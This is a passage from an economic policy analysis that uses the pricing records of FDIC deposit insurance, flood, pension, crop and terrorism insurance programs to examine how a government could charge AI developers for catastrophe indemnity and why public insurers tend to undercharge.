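The 1993 schedule sorted banks into nine groups by examiners' ratings and capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before the insurer pays. The safest group paid 23 basis points and the riskiest 31. When the FDIC later studied banks from 1985 to 2000, it found that 0.77 percent of the safest group failed within five years, against 28.84 percent of the riskiest. The riskiest banks were 37 times as likely to fail but paid only a third more. The FDIC had kept the range narrow partly because it needed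 revenue from the safe majority and partly because it feared that charging weak banks for their full risk would make them fail.

Even that small difference soon stopped mattering to most banks. A 1996 law barred the FDIC from charging healthy banks while the fund held at least 1.25 percent of insured deposits. For about ten years, more than 95 percent of banks paid nothing. The FDIC's chairman told Congress in 2005 that over 1,100 new banks held $262 billion in deposits without ever having paid a premium. The Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which Congress passed in February 2006, let the FDIC charge every bank again.

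The financial crisis then emptied the fund. At the end of 2009 the FDIC made banks prepay about three years of premiums, which raised roughly $46 billion. This gave the fund cash without increasing the total banks owed, so it was in effect a loan from the industry. In 2011 the FDIC began using a scorecard to set large banks' rates.

In March 2023 the government also protected deposits above the legal limit at two failed banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank. To recover the cost, which the FDIC's *Special Assessment Pursuant to Systemic Risk Determination* puts at $16.3 billion, the FDIC charged about 115 banking organizations a retrospective premium. Each paid 3.36 basis points a quarter on its uninsured deposits above $5 billion, so an organization with $25 billion in uninsured deposits paid about $6.7 million a quarter. The FDIC used deposits from the end of 2022, so banks could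 not avoid the charge by moving money. But it based the charge on the amount of uninsured deposits at each surviving bank, regardless of how likely that bank was to fail.

The fund has since recovered, and in June 2026 the FDIC proposed cutting initial rates by two basis points for small banks and one for large banks (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A bank's premium therefore depends partly on how full the fund is. An AI premium set the same way would tend to fall after several years with few losses, even if newer models were more dangerous.

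### How the FDIC turns risk into a rate

The FDIC calculates a bank's premium by multiplying its rate by the difference between its average assets and its average tangible equity, a measure of the owners' capital. Before 2011 it applied the rate only to domestic deposits, so a bank could lower its premium by borrowing in other ways.

Much of the rate depends on examiners' opinions. Supervisors grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (the CAMELS ratings). For an established small bank, a statistical model combines these ratings with seven balance-sheet measures, including capital, profits, overdue loans and rapid growth, to estimate the chance of failure within three years. The bank's overall rating then limits where its rate can start. FDIC's *Assessments, Revised Deposit Insurance Assessment Rates* (2022)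 raised rates by two basis points, so a bank rated 1 or 2 starts at no more than 18 basis points and a bank rated 4 or 5 starts at no less than 18.

For most large banks, the scorecard gives a performance score:

performance = 0.3 × ratings + 0.5 × asset stress + 0.2 × funding stress

Higher scores mean more risk. Concentration in risky assets makes up 35 percent of the asset-stress score, which makes up half of the total score. A 20-point increase in the concentration score therefore adds 0.5 × 0.35 × 20, or 3.5 points, to the total. The FDIC combines the total score with an estimate of what it would lose if the bank failed, and converts the result into a premium rate. Officials can make limited adjustments for risks that the scorecard misses.

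Initial rates have run from 5 to 32 basis points since January 2023, according to FDIC (2024). Take two small banks, each with $1 billion of assets and $100 million of tangible equity, one at each end of the schedule:

Safe bank: $900 million × 0.05% = $450,000 a year

Risky bank: $900 million × 0.32% = $2.88 million a year

The risky bank could save $2.43 million a year by becoming as safe as the other. Long-term unsecured debt, whose holders lose money before the FDIC does, can lower either bank's premium. Large banks that rely heavily on deposits from brokers can pay premiums of up to 42 basis points.

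### Do the riskiest banks pay enough?

Premiums for 2007, when the FDIC used four categories, can be roughly compared with fair premiums. The last column of the table assumes that the FDIC loses 20 percent of the charged amount when a bank fails and that each group's five-year failure rate is spread evenly over the five years.

| Group | Failed within five years (2007–2012 data) | Rate charged in 2007–08 (basis points) | Fair rate under the assumptions (basis points) |
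|---|---|---|---|
| Category I, safest quarter | 0.51% | 5 | 2 |
| Category I, riskiest quarter | 4.57% | up to 7 | 18 |
| Category II | 4.82% | 10 | 19 |
| Category III | 13.09% | 28 | 52 |
| Category IV | 60.60% | 43 | 242 |

These failure rates come from a banking crisis, so fair premiums would be lower over a longer period. The relative prices would still be wrong, because Category IV banks failed about 120 times as often as the safest quarter and paid less than nine times as much. Garnett and colleagues acknowledge that the three riskier categories paid far less than their historical cost, again because a fair charge might have caused the failures it was meant to cover.

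Officials setting premiums for AI developers would face the same choice over the most dangerous one, since a fair premium might put it out of business. A government that considers AI developers important to national security would be tempted to undercharge that developer in particular.

The FDIC also had trouble telling safe banks from risky ones before the crisis. So few banks had failed in the years before 2006 that it based its small-bank formula on the chance that examiners would downgrade a bank within a year, rather than the chance that the bank would fail. It later checked the method with an accuracy ratio, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. At the end of 2006, the method scored only 0.35 at predicting which banks would fail over the next three years. It scored 0.94 at the end of 2010, but by then much of the damage was visible. Its replacement would have scored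 0.70 in 2006, but that test favors the replacement, which the FDIC built with data from those same failures.

An AI insurer would have to rely on indirect measures of risk, such as safety tests, and choose them in years without a catastrophe. The FDIC's experience suggests that such measures may work worst when a warning would be most useful.

The premiums paid by the banks that failed in 2023 do not appear to be public, because the rates depend partly on confidential ratings, but the rate schedule limits what they could have been. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion of assets, which implies that its premiums were charged on roughly $190 billion. At the rates in force when it failed, it could have owed between $48 million and $800 million a year. Its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to FDIC testimony republished by Compliance Alliance,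 so even premiums at the highest rate would have taken about 20 years to cover the loss.

Silicon Valley Bank failed because its long-term bonds lost value as interest rates rose and its uninsured depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The scorecard's asset measures mostly capture bad loans and other risky assets, and its main funding measure counts uninsured checking accounts as stable deposits. The formula was therefore poorly suited to detecting either problem, though examiners could reflect them in their ratings.

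### Why a guarantee is worth more to a risky firm

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, even if its value has fallen below that price. Merton (1977) showed in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* that a deposit guarantee is equivalent to a put option. If a bank's assets become worth less than it owes depositors, its owners can in effect hand the assets to the insurer, which pays the depositors in full. If the assets rise in value, the owners keep the gain.

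Craine (1995) writes out the formula in *Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance and Bank Charter Policy*. For a one-year guarantee on deposits that pay the risk-free interest rate, it simplifies to

*G* = *D* × N(*y* + *σ*) − *V* × N(*y*), where *y* = ln(*D*/*V*)/*σ* − *σ*/2

*G* is the value of the guarantee, *V* the value of the bank's assets and *D* its deposits. The volatility, *σ*, measures how much the assets' value typically moves in a year. N gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets.

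For a bank with $1 billion of assets:

| Deposits | Volatility | Value of the guarantee | Fair rate on deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | 5% | $0.3 million | 3 basis points |
| $900 million | 10% | $7.1 million | 79 basis points |
| $950 million | 5% | $3.9 million | 41 basis points |

Doubling the volatility makes the guarantee more than 20 times as valuable, and halving the owners' capital makes it about 13 times as valuable. Under a flat premium, the owners of the first bank would gain $6.8 million by switching to the riskier assets, even if those assets were worth no more on average.

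An AI indemnity gives a developer's owners a similar option, because they keep the profits from a risky release while the state pays for most of the damage. But Merton's formula would price it poorly. The formula describes assets whose value changes gradually, so an analyst can estimate their volatility from past prices. A developer's share price mostly reflects expected sales, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would hardly affect it. The formula also limits the guarantor's loss to the bank's deposits, whereas the developer in the running example could owe outsiders ten times what it is worth.

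The method can work for a new industry if the relevant assets have market prices. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, which also had no insurance history. There are no comparable market prices for the harm an AI model might do.

### When fair pricing is impossible

Merton's formula works only if the insurer can see how risky a bank's assets are. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992), in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, study the case where only the bank knows. In their model, the insurer offers banks a choice of premiums tied to the capital they report, hoping that each bank will choose the premium that fits its risk. They prove that in a competitive, deregulated market, the insurer can't charge risk-based premiums and keep banks honest unless banks receive a subsidy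 linked to their deposits. The one exception is when the insurer is less averse to risk than anyone else in the economy.

The two banks with $900 million of deposits show why. The riskier one saves $6.8 million if it passes for the safer one. Suppose the insurer requires any bank that claims to be safe to replace $100 million of deposits with capital. The fair premium for a safe bank then falls almost to zero, but the guarantee is still worth about $0.4 million to the riskier bank. That bank still lies, because it would gain nothing by paying the fair premium for its own risk. The capital requirement doesn't deter it because, in a perfectly competitive market, capital costs its owners no more than deposits do.

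A subsidy for taking deposits changes this. If a bank earns an extra 1 percent on each dollar of deposits, replacing $100 million of deposits costs it $1 million. That is more than the riskier bank would gain by lying. The safe bank accepts the $1 million cost because calling itself risky would cost it $6.8 million. Both banks now report their risk honestly, but only because of the subsidy.

The theorem doesn't rule out fair premiums for developers, because frontier AI is not perfectly competitive and a government may well be more willing than any investor to bear a catastrophic risk. A harder problem, by the same reasoning, is that a developer's owners, unlike a bank's, can't put up enough capital to cover most plausible losses. Suppose one developer has a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and another 1 percent. With a $10 billion retention, their fair premiums are $490 million and $4.9 billion.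 The state could require any developer that claims the lower risk to put all $50 billion of its value at stake, in return for a premium of $450 million. Including the retention, the riskier developer's expected cost would be $950 million if it lied and $5 billion if it told the truth, so it would lie and save about $4 billion a year.

Other economists have challenged or extended the result. Freixas and Rochet, in *Fair pricing of deposit insurance*, show that fair pricing becomes possible once private banks have a real economic reason to manage deposits, but argue that it is never desirable because of adverse selection. Craine would let institutions that hold only publicly traded assets offer insured accounts, leaving private investors to fund the lending that outsiders can't assess. A state could similarly indemnify only those uses of an AI model that it can inspect. That would make the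 cover easier to price, but might exclude the most dangerous activities. These are all models of very simple banks, as Kupiec and O'Brien (1998) caution in *Deposit Insurance, Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy*, and they are more useful for identifying obstacles than for setting a rate.

### Did banks become safer?

Riskier banks pay higher premiums, so comparing banks that pay high premiums with those that pay low ones reveals little about how premiums affect risk-taking. Shoukry (2020), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, instead used a period when similar institutions paid different premiums. In the mid-1990s the FDIC ran two funds, one mainly for commercial banks and the other mainly for savings institutions. The bank fund reached its legal target first, so its members' premiums fell in July 1995. Members of the savings fund kept paying the old rates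 until the end of 1996. During those six quarters, a healthy savings institution with $1 billion of deposits paid premiums at a rate of $2.3 million a year, while a similar bank paid at a rate of $400,000 a year at first and then nothing.

Shoukry, an FDIC economist, compared 565 members of the savings fund with 539 similar members of the bank fund. The institutions paying higher premiums cut deposits as a share of their liabilities by about 1.2 percentage points and borrowed from a source that carried no premium. They still bore most of the cost, and their annual return on assets fell by about 0.17 percentage points relative to the other group, a fifth of what they had been earning.

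The new schedule for the bank fund also gave members more reason to become safer. Before 1996, a member with too little capital and a middling rating could cut its premium by only one basis point if it raised its capital to an adequate level, but from 1996 it could cut it by 14. Around the time of the change, risky members of the bank fund were more likely to improve than risky members of the savings fund, and safe members were less likely to deteriorate. These differences mostly disappeared once both funds had the same schedule.

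This is good evidence that banks respond to premiums, but weaker evidence that they became safer overall. Shoukry measured safety with the same capital ratios and ratings that determined the premium, so a bank could improve on both while taking risks that neither measured. Some of the improvement began before the premiums changed, which he attributes to banks preparing for the new schedule. Institutions paying higher premiums also held less cash and made more loans, perhaps to earn back the added expense.

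Some banks avoided the savings fund's higher rate by moving deposits. In 1995, Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to another bank. The amount charged at the higher rate fell by about $7 billion for the seller but rose by only about $3 billion for the buyer. A quirk in the rules had let roughly $4 billion escape that rate, though neither bank had become safer. An AI developer might similarly try to avoid a higher premium by training a model through an affiliate or abroad.

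### How far the comparison goes

The FDIC insures thousands of banks and has hundreds of failures to learn from. If five AI developers each had a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, their insurer would expect one about every 200 years, so it could not run the check that exposed the weakness of the FDIC's 2006 formula.

Large banks are a closer match for AI developers. Too few of them failed in the financial crisis for the FDIC to base a formula on failures alone, so its staff ranked large banks mainly by their own judgment of the risk, then chose the scorecard measures that best predicted this ranking. Officials could rank AI developers the same way without any loss data. But a formula built to match officials' opinions will also reproduce their mistakes, and a ranking, like safety tests, can't determine how large the premiums should be. The FDIC could at least use decades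 of bank losses to set the overall level of premiums.

The FDIC can also spread a loss across the industry afterwards, as it did in 2023. If one of five developers caused the $500 billion catastrophe, the other four would each have to pay $122.5 billion to cover the treasury's share. That is more than twice what each would be worth if all were the same size as the developer in the example.

Finally, banks have always faced examinations and the threat of closure alongside risk-based premiums. Examiners normally visit each bank every 12 or 18 months, and a rule issued in September 2026 could move nearly 200 more banks to the longer interval, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. As a bank's capital falls, regulators must impose stricter limits on it, and they can close it while it still has assets to sell. Examiners produce much of the information used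 to set the premium, and the threat of closure gives banks a separate reason to stay safe. A government that charged AI developers risk-based premiums without similar oversight would have less information for setting them and no way to stop a risky developer that was willing to pay.

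## Why do public insurance programs charge too little?

Three other American programs insure homes against floods, private pensions against plan failures, and farmers against bad harvests and falling prices. In all three, taxpayers have paid large costs that premiums did not cover.

Public insurance programs may charge too little for four reasons. Officials may underestimate the risk. Congress may want to subsidize customers. It may also set premiums in law and not update them as the risk changes. Finally, customers may lobby harder for low premiums than taxpayers lobby against them, because each customer gains far more than any taxpayer loses.

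### Flood insurance

Floods on the Mississippi in 1927 and 1928 bankrupted several private insurers, and ordinary home insurance has excluded floods ever since. Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968 to provide the missing coverage. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs the program, which has about 4.6 million policies in force.

From the start, the National Flood Insurance Program deliberately subsidized rates for owners of existing homes. Owners of new homes were supposed to pay actuarially fair rates, to discourage building in flood-prone areas. Collier, Keys and Mulder (2026), in *A proposal for a US federal property reinsurer*, write that Congress intended the subsidy to be temporary, but it lasted for decades. Poor risk estimates made the underpricing worse. The program's maps divided land only by whether the yearly chance of a flood was at least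 1 percent, so owners of homes with very different risks could pay the same rate. Many maps were out of date, and communities fought to keep risky areas out of the high-risk zones.

The National Flood Insurance Program's premiums were too low to cover the claims from Hurricane Katrina, so it had to borrow, and by the end of 2007 it owed the Treasury $17.7 billion. The debt led Congress to pass a law in 2012 that began to phase out the subsidies for older homes. Politicians from coastal states objected, and in 2014 Congress slowed or reversed many of the premium increases.

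In October 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the federal flood insurance program's debt so that the program could pay claims from three more hurricanes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*, the program borrowed another $2 billion in February 2025 and now owes $22.5 billion. The cancelled and outstanding debts total $38.5 billion, which is also GAO's figure for the program's borrowing since 2005, so premiums have produced no lasting reduction in the debt.

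FEMA improved its estimates with Risk Rating 2.0, a pricing method it put in place by April 2023. The method uses catastrophe models to price each property by its own flood risk and rebuilding cost. Congress had not reversed it by March 2026, but the law still limits yearly increases, to 18 percent for most policyholders. At that pace, a premium that needs to triple takes seven years. *Flood Risk Mitigation* (Cackley 2026), GAO's testimony to a House subcommittee, reported that 66 percent of policies were still discounted in December 2022. GAO expected that 95 percent of them would not reach the full price until 2037, by which time the shortfall would total $26.7 billion.

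FEMA now has an estimate of what each owner should pay, so most of the remaining gap is a choice by Congress. The benefits are concentrated in a small share of properties. Homes that flood repeatedly account for about 2.5 percent of policies, but properties with two or more losses had received 48 percent of all claim payments by the end of 2021. Lawmakers who defend low rates can also dispute FEMA's estimates. Representative Troy Carter of New Orleans argued that FEMA could have calculated the risk in many other ways, according to The Advocate's *Louisiana lawmakers pan GAO report on FEMA flood insurance pricing*.

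### Pension insurance

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a government corporation, insures about 30 million people whose private pension plans promise a fixed monthly income. Congress sets its premiums. The PBGC has one fund for plans run by a single employer and another for multiemployer plans, which unions negotiate with several companies. Neither fund can use the other's money, and they have fared very differently.

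In the multiemployer fund, every plan pays the same amount per member, whether it is sound or failing. The Congressional Research Service's *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC)* (2026) gives the full history of the rates. Congress left the multiemployer rate at $2.60 per member a year from 1988 to 2005. In 2014, when the rate was $12, the fund's deficit jumped from $8.3 billion to $42.4 billion because several large plans had become likely to run out of money. Congress more than doubled the rate the next year, but PBGC still expected the fund to be empty by about 2026.

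Congress rescued multiemployer pension plans with taxpayers' money in 2021. By May 2026, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC) had approved $77.9 billion for 161 plans, which do not have to repay it. PBGC's multiemployer fund collected $426 million in premiums in fiscal 2025. At that rate, it would take more than 180 years to raise $77.9 billion.

The rescue also paid for more than PBGC had insured. PBGC guarantees at most $12,870 a year to someone with 30 years of service in a multiemployer plan, but Congress gave the plans enough to pay full benefits through 2051. Congress did this even though, under the 1974 law that created PBGC, the United States is not liable for the agency's debts. It could likewise pay more than the dollar limit on an AI indemnity if the victims were numerous and sympathetic.

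Single-employer plans have paid a partly risk-based premium since 1988. On top of a flat amount per member, an employer pays a charge on its plan's unfunded benefits, the gap between what the plan has promised and what it holds. This charge rises with the size of the possible loss but does not depend on how likely the employer is to fail, so a struggling airline and a thriving software company with equal gaps pay the same charge. The charge is now $52 per $1,000 of unfunded benefits, up to $751 per member, so it stops rising once the gap exceeds about $14,400 per member.

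Congress kept this charge at $9 from 1991 to 2013, and the fund was in deficit from 2002 to 2017. Laws passed between 2012 and 2015 raised the charge to $43 by 2019. The fund went from a deficit of $29.1 billion in 2012 to a surplus of $62.2 billion at the end of fiscal 2025. Higher premiums explain only part of this improvement. The fund also earned good investment returns for many years, and its liabilities fell by $40 billion between 2020 and 2022, probably because higher interest rates reduced the present value of future pensions.

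Congress also raised premiums because they count as income in the federal budget, so lawmakers could use them to offset other spending. Employers now want lower premiums, and the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) has suggested that Congress consider changing how it sets them. They have a case, because PBGC's latest projections include no scenario in which the single-employer fund runs out within ten years. A legislature can set premiums too low for two decades and then too high.

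### Crop insurance

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) must set total crop insurance premiums close to the actuarially fair level (farmdoc daily, University of Illinois, 2026), but farmers pay only part of that total. The government pays about 67 percent of it on average, and also pays the private insurers that sell the policies (Congressional Budget Office, *USDA Farm Programs*, 2026).

Federal crop insurance charges farmers too little because Congress deliberately subsidizes their premiums, not because USDA has underestimated the overall risk. Yearly figures in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Cashing in on Crop Insurance* (2026) show that farmers paid $52.8 billion in premiums from 2016 to 2025 and received $113.2 billion in claims, or $2.14 for every dollar they paid. But GAO puts the government's share of premiums at over 60 percent in recent years, so total premiums were probably above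 $130 billion, more than enough to cover the claims.

USDA's prices may be less accurate within individual states. In Illinois, Iowa and Indiana, claims are routinely lower than even the farmers' share of the premium, while in Texas and Florida they almost always exceed it. Midwestern farmers may be paying too much, but a decade without a severe drought there would produce the same pattern.

The subsidies have grown under both parties. In 2025 Congress raised the subsidy rate on most basic policies by three to five percentage points. USDA had already begun raising the rate on one supplementary policy without new legislation (farmdoc daily, 2025). The Biden administration raised that rate from about half or less to 65 percent for crops harvested in 2025, and the Trump administration raised it to 80 percent for 2026.

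Insurers benefit too. The Cato Institute's *Federal Crop Insurance*, a libertarian critique, uses official projections to estimate that the program will cost taxpayers $14.7 billion in 2026, including $5.1 billion that goes to the insurers. A 2014 law bars USDA from renegotiating its agreement with them in a way that lowers their expected underwriting gains. GAO's *Crop Insurance* asks Congress to consider repealing that provision and reducing subsidies for the highest-income farmers, a step GAO first suggested in 2015.

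According to AgWeb, a farm news site, cutting those farmers' subsidy rate by 15 percentage points would have saved only about $15 million in 2022, but Congress had not made even that small cut. The beneficiaries are well organized. IATP, a farm policy group, notes that the American Farm Bureau Federation supported the 2025 increase and is affiliated with one of the 12 approved insurers.

### Would AI developers get the same discounts?

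The table compares the causes of underpricing in each program with what an AI indemnity might face.

| Cause | Flood | Pensions | Crops | AI indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor estimates | Large until Risk Rating 2.0 | Partly, for multiemployer plans | Small overall | Severe |
| Deliberate subsidy | Older homes, then caps on increases | The 2021 rescue | Most of the farmer's premium | Likely if officials fear losing a technological race |
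| Congress's control of rates | Limits yearly increases | Sets every rate | Sets most subsidy rates | Depends on the law |
| Concentrated beneficiaries | Owners of high-risk homes | Members of failing plans | Large farms and 12 insurers | A few developers |

Poor estimates would be a much bigger problem for AI than for flood insurance. Flood officials have models and decades of claims data, and lawmakers still dispute their figures. If credible estimates of an AI developer's risk differed a hundredfold, as in the earlier example, its lobbyists could hire experts to defend the lower estimate instead of asking for a subsidy.

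Hardship is a weaker argument for giving a discount to a company worth $50 billion than for helping a retired miner or a family in a flooded house. The argument could instead be strategic importance, especially if officials believed that a high premium would help China's developers.

The developers would also have strong reasons to lobby for lower premiums. If five developers each owed $490 million a year, halving the premium would save each of them $245 million a year and cost the average American about $3.60. The developers have fewer votes behind them than farmers or flood policyholders, and politicians on the left and right already oppose bailing them out. That opposition would make an open subsidy hard to pass, but it would be less likely to stop a small change to a technical formula, which few voters would notice.

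Crop insurers profit as intermediaries between the government and farmers. AI indemnification would have no equivalent group of beneficiaries, because the government would sell indemnities directly to developers. Public reinsurance would bring such intermediaries back.

Years without a claim would also create pressure to lower premiums, like the pressure that led Congress to exempt most banks from them for a decade. If five developers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe in 20 years. In that case, the government would have collected $49 billion in premiums and paid no claims. Developers would call this overcharging, as employers do with PBGC's pension insurance surplus. PBGC can test its surplus against thousands of past plan failures, but an AI agency would have no past catastrophes to use for such a test.

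### Automatic rules and visible subsidies

Since 2007, PBGC's flat premium for single-employer plans has risen automatically with average wages. This keeps inflation from eroding it, but wages are a poor guide to pension risk. The crop program has a better rule, because USDA must aim for total premiums that match expected claims, and it gets new evidence from each harvest. An AI law could similarly require the agency to charge the average of its latest risk estimates unless Congress voted for a different premium. Congress would then have to override an unwelcome estimate openly, though the agency could still produce one that was politically convenient.

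A cap on yearly increases would be especially harmful for AI because the risk could grow much faster than flood risk. Suppose a developer pays a fair premium of $490 million a year, and its new model makes a catastrophe ten times as likely. If increases were limited to 18 percent a year, the premium would take 14 years to reach the new fair level of $4.9 billion. That one developer would underpay by about $39 billion in the meantime.

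If Congress wants to help customers, it can charge the full premium and subsidize them separately. In 2023, GAO recommended that Congress do this for flood insurance by giving money to owners who can't afford their premiums instead of limiting everyone's increases. A House bill introduced in December 2025 would create such a program, according to EESI, an environmental policy group, but Congress had not enacted the reform by February 2026.

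The form of the help matters as much as the amount. In the earlier example, $1 billion of extra care lowered a developer's fair premium by $2 billion. If the government paid 67 percent of every premium, as it does for crops, the developer would save only $660 million, less than the care cost, and would not spend the money. If the government instead gave a grant that did not change with the premium, the developer would keep the whole $2 billion saving. Taxpayers would also see what the help cost.

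### The proposal for a federal property reinsurer

Collier, Keys and Mulder's proposal, published by the Brookings Institution's Hamilton Project in March 2026, is meant to avoid the flood program's mistakes. A federal company called US Re would sell reinsurance to home insurers for the most extreme disasters. It would charge for risk, cover only what private markets handle badly, and maintain credibility by staying independent and able to pay.

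They divide the price of catastrophe reinsurance into three parts:

premium = expected loss + cost of capital + allowance for uncertainty

Private reinsurers charge much more than the expected loss, because they must hold enough capital for a terrible year and may have misjudged the risk. Their prices roughly doubled between 2017 and 2024. A government can borrow cheaply and would survive any hurricane, so US Re could charge less for capital and uncertainty while still charging the full expected loss. Collier and colleagues cite a study that found Australia's public cyclone reinsurance lowered premiums by 21 percent.

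For AI, the expected loss is the hardest part of the premium to calculate. Even commercial hurricane models produce substantially different estimates. A government that is indifferent to uncertainty can drop the allowance for it, but should still charge for the average of the plausible estimates rather than the lowest.

US Re would have long-term authorization and a scientific board with staggered terms to protect its prices from politics. The flood program needs regular reauthorization, which gives Congress repeated chances to change its prices. When Congress let the program lapse in October and November 2025, nobody could buy a policy for 43 days. The need for reauthorization is an argument against the sunset clause in Trout's AI program, since each expiry would give developers a chance to renegotiate their premiums. But a permanent program would make it harder to hand the risk back to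 private insurers as they became able to bear it.

A public insurer that is independent of Congress can still charge too little, because a president can hold prices down too, as USDA's increases in the crop subsidy show. Collier and colleagues concede that no public reinsurer could be fully immune to political pressure, especially as presidents gain more control over federal agencies. They prefer reinsurance to selling policies directly partly because homeowners wouldn't see US Re's prices, and so wouldn't complain about them to their representatives. That advantage would be small for AI, because the customers would be a few companies that follow every change in the premium.

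The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group for insurers, objects that US Re would shift costs to taxpayers without addressing what makes home insurance expensive, such as bad building codes and litigation (*Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?*, Insurance Journal, 2026). The taxpayer objection is weaker if US Re really charges the full expected loss, but the flood program was also supposed to end its discounts.

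*A Federal Reinsurer Could Help—If It Serves the Public Interest*, by the environmental group NRDC, supports creating a federal reinsurer, US Re, with conditions. NRDC worries that insurers would keep the savings from cheaper reinsurance instead of lowering premiums. In exchange for federal cover, it would require insurers to share data and keep serving risky areas. It also suggests a narrower program that reinsures only the state-created insurers of last resort. NRDC mainly objects that US Re would have no duty to reduce disaster damage, so its cost would grow as the climate worsened.

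The flood program's record supports NRDC on that last point. Collier and colleagues report research showing that the program's building standards reduced flood losses even while its premiums were far too low. Safety requirements for AI developers could likewise do some good even if lobbying pushed premiums too low, as long as the same lobbying did not weaken the requirements.

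## What do terrorism and pandemic insurance schemes show?

Under its terrorism insurance program, the American government has promised since 2002 to pay much of what insurers would owe businesses after a large terrorist attack. It charges nothing in advance and would collect money from policyholders only afterwards. The program appeals to people designing an AI backstop because it covers a danger with few past losses and potentially enormous future ones. But it protects insurers and the businesses that terrorists might attack, while an AI indemnity would protect the company whose product did the damage.

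### From an attack to a federal payment

The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, and many then refused to cover terrorism at almost any price. Trout and colleagues put the total economic cost at about $150 billion, with only $56 billion of it from deaths and destroyed property. They blame most of the rest on fear, but insurers' withdrawal added to the cost. Airlines and builders had loans that required insurance, so planes stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped.

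Congress responded in November 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which it meant to last three years. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their business customers, and the Treasury reinsures them without charging a premium. Webel (2025), in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, describes how the program would work after an attack:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies the attack as an act of terrorism. It must have caused more than $5 million of insured losses.
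2. Insured losses from certified attacks must exceed $200 million in that year.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums in the kinds of insurance the program covers.
4. The Treasury pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above its deductible, and the insurer pays 20 percent.
5. Once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither the Treasury nor the insurers owe anything more.
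6. In later years, the Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country.

The surcharge depends on the industry's aggregate retention, which for 2025 was the smaller of about $53.3 billion and the total insured loss. The Treasury subtracts the losses that insurers have borne from this amount and must collect 140 percent of the difference. It may also choose to recover the rest of its payments, but that extra surcharge can't exceed 3 percent of premiums.

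Suppose an attack does $60 billion of insured damage, about as much as September 11, and the loss falls equally on ten insurers with $10 billion each in eligible premiums. Each has a deductible of $2 billion, so together they pay the first $20 billion. Of the remaining $40 billion, the Treasury pays $32 billion and the insurers $8 billion, which brings the insurers' total to $28 billion. The required surcharge is then

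1.4 × ($53.3 billion − $28 billion) = $35.4 billion

The Treasury gets back $3.4 billion more than it paid. The table shows the same calculation for other losses, in billions of dollars:

| Insured loss | Insurers pay | Treasury pays at first | Required surcharges | Treasury's final cost | Left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 24 | 16 | 22.4 | −6.4 | 0 |
| 60 | 28 | 32 | 35.4 | −3.4 | 0 |
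| 100 | 36 | 64 | 24.2 | 39.8 | 0 |
| 500 | 36 | 64 | 24.2 | 39.8 | 400 |

For middle-sized attacks, the program works like a compulsory loan. The Treasury pays at once, and all businesses that buy commercial insurance repay the money with a 40 percent markup. Taxpayers bear a lasting cost only in the largest attacks, and the annual cap limits that cost. If an attack caused losses as large as the AI catastrophe in the running example, the cap would leave $400 billion of them with the businesses whose property was damaged. That is not much less than the $450 billion that victims would bear under ordinary liability.

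Current law also requires the Treasury to finish collecting the surcharge by September 2029. Premiums for the eligible kinds of insurance came to $314.1 billion in 2024, so if an attack in 2027 left two years to collect $35.4 billion, the surcharge would add nearly 6 percent to business insurance bills. Policyholders could bear that increase after an attack on one city, but it would be harder to bear if the disaster had hit most of them.

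### A temporary program in its third decade

The program is due to expire at the end of 2027. The House passed an extension to 2034 on June 29, 2026, according to the Office of Congressman Mike Flood, the bill's sponsor. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reported that the two bills differ, so the chambers still had to agree on one text. If neither bill becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, both will lapse and the next Congress would have to start again.

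Congress has extended the terrorism insurance program four times. These renewals have mostly been good for taxpayers, whereas lawmakers used renewals of the flood program to hold prices down. Insurers' deductible has risen from 7 to 20 percent of premiums, their share of losses above it has doubled from 10 to 20 percent, and the yearly loss at which federal payments can start has risen from $5 million to $200 million. A broker and an industry association thought insurers could adapt because the changes were gradual and expected, according to Naamane's statement for GAO, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (2025).

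This gives some support to the sunset clause in Trout's AI program, which would shift risk to private parties as they became able to bear it. Insurers did become able to bear more, as their combined capital roughly doubled after inflation, from $523 billion at the start of 2002 to $1.08 trillion at the end of 2024. But an AI developer's capacity to pay might not keep pace with the damage its models could do, and the shift of terrorism risk to private parties has largely stopped. The 2019 renewal changed almost nothing except the program's expiration date. According to Roundtable Weekly, this year's House bill would mainly raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029 and set a 90-day timetable for the Treasury's decision.

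How much the government pays depends a good deal on the scheme's terms. GAO modeled a $50 billion loss under the 2014 rules and found that the government would bear $23 billion after surcharges. Raising the industry's aggregate retention from $27.5 billion to $35 billion cut that to $15 billion. To save as much through the deductible, Congress would have had to raise it from 20 percent of premiums to more than 35 percent. Raising the insurers' share of losses above the deductible saved nothing in this example, because it only replaced money that the Treasury would have recovered through surcharges.

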